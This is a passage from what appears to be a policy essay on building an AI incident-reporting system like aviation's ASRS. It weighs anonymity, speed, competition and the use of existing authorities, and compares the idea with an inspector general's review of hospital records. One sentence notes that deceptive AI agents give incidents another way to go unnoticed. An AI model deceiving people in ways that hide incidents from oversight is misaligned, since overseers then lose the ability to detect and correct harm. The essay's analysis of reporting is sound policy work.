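Anonymity is the hardest of these problems to get around, and an exact copy of ASRS is unlikely to work for AI. The argument about speed is weaker, because many of the lessons of 2026 were about network access, monitoring and who tells whom inside a company, and these still apply when the models change. Competition strengthens the case for a government intermediary like NASA. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing authorities could act on many of the problems that a reporting system reveals, without a new AI regulator.

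Deceptive AI agents make the hospital results more relevant, because deception is one more reason for incidents to go unnoticed. AI has too few developers for a study like Romanosky's, which depended on having 50 states and laws that took effect at different times. But the inspector general could find that hospitals were missing most of the harm without comparing different laws, because it had access to the records and enough doctors to read them.
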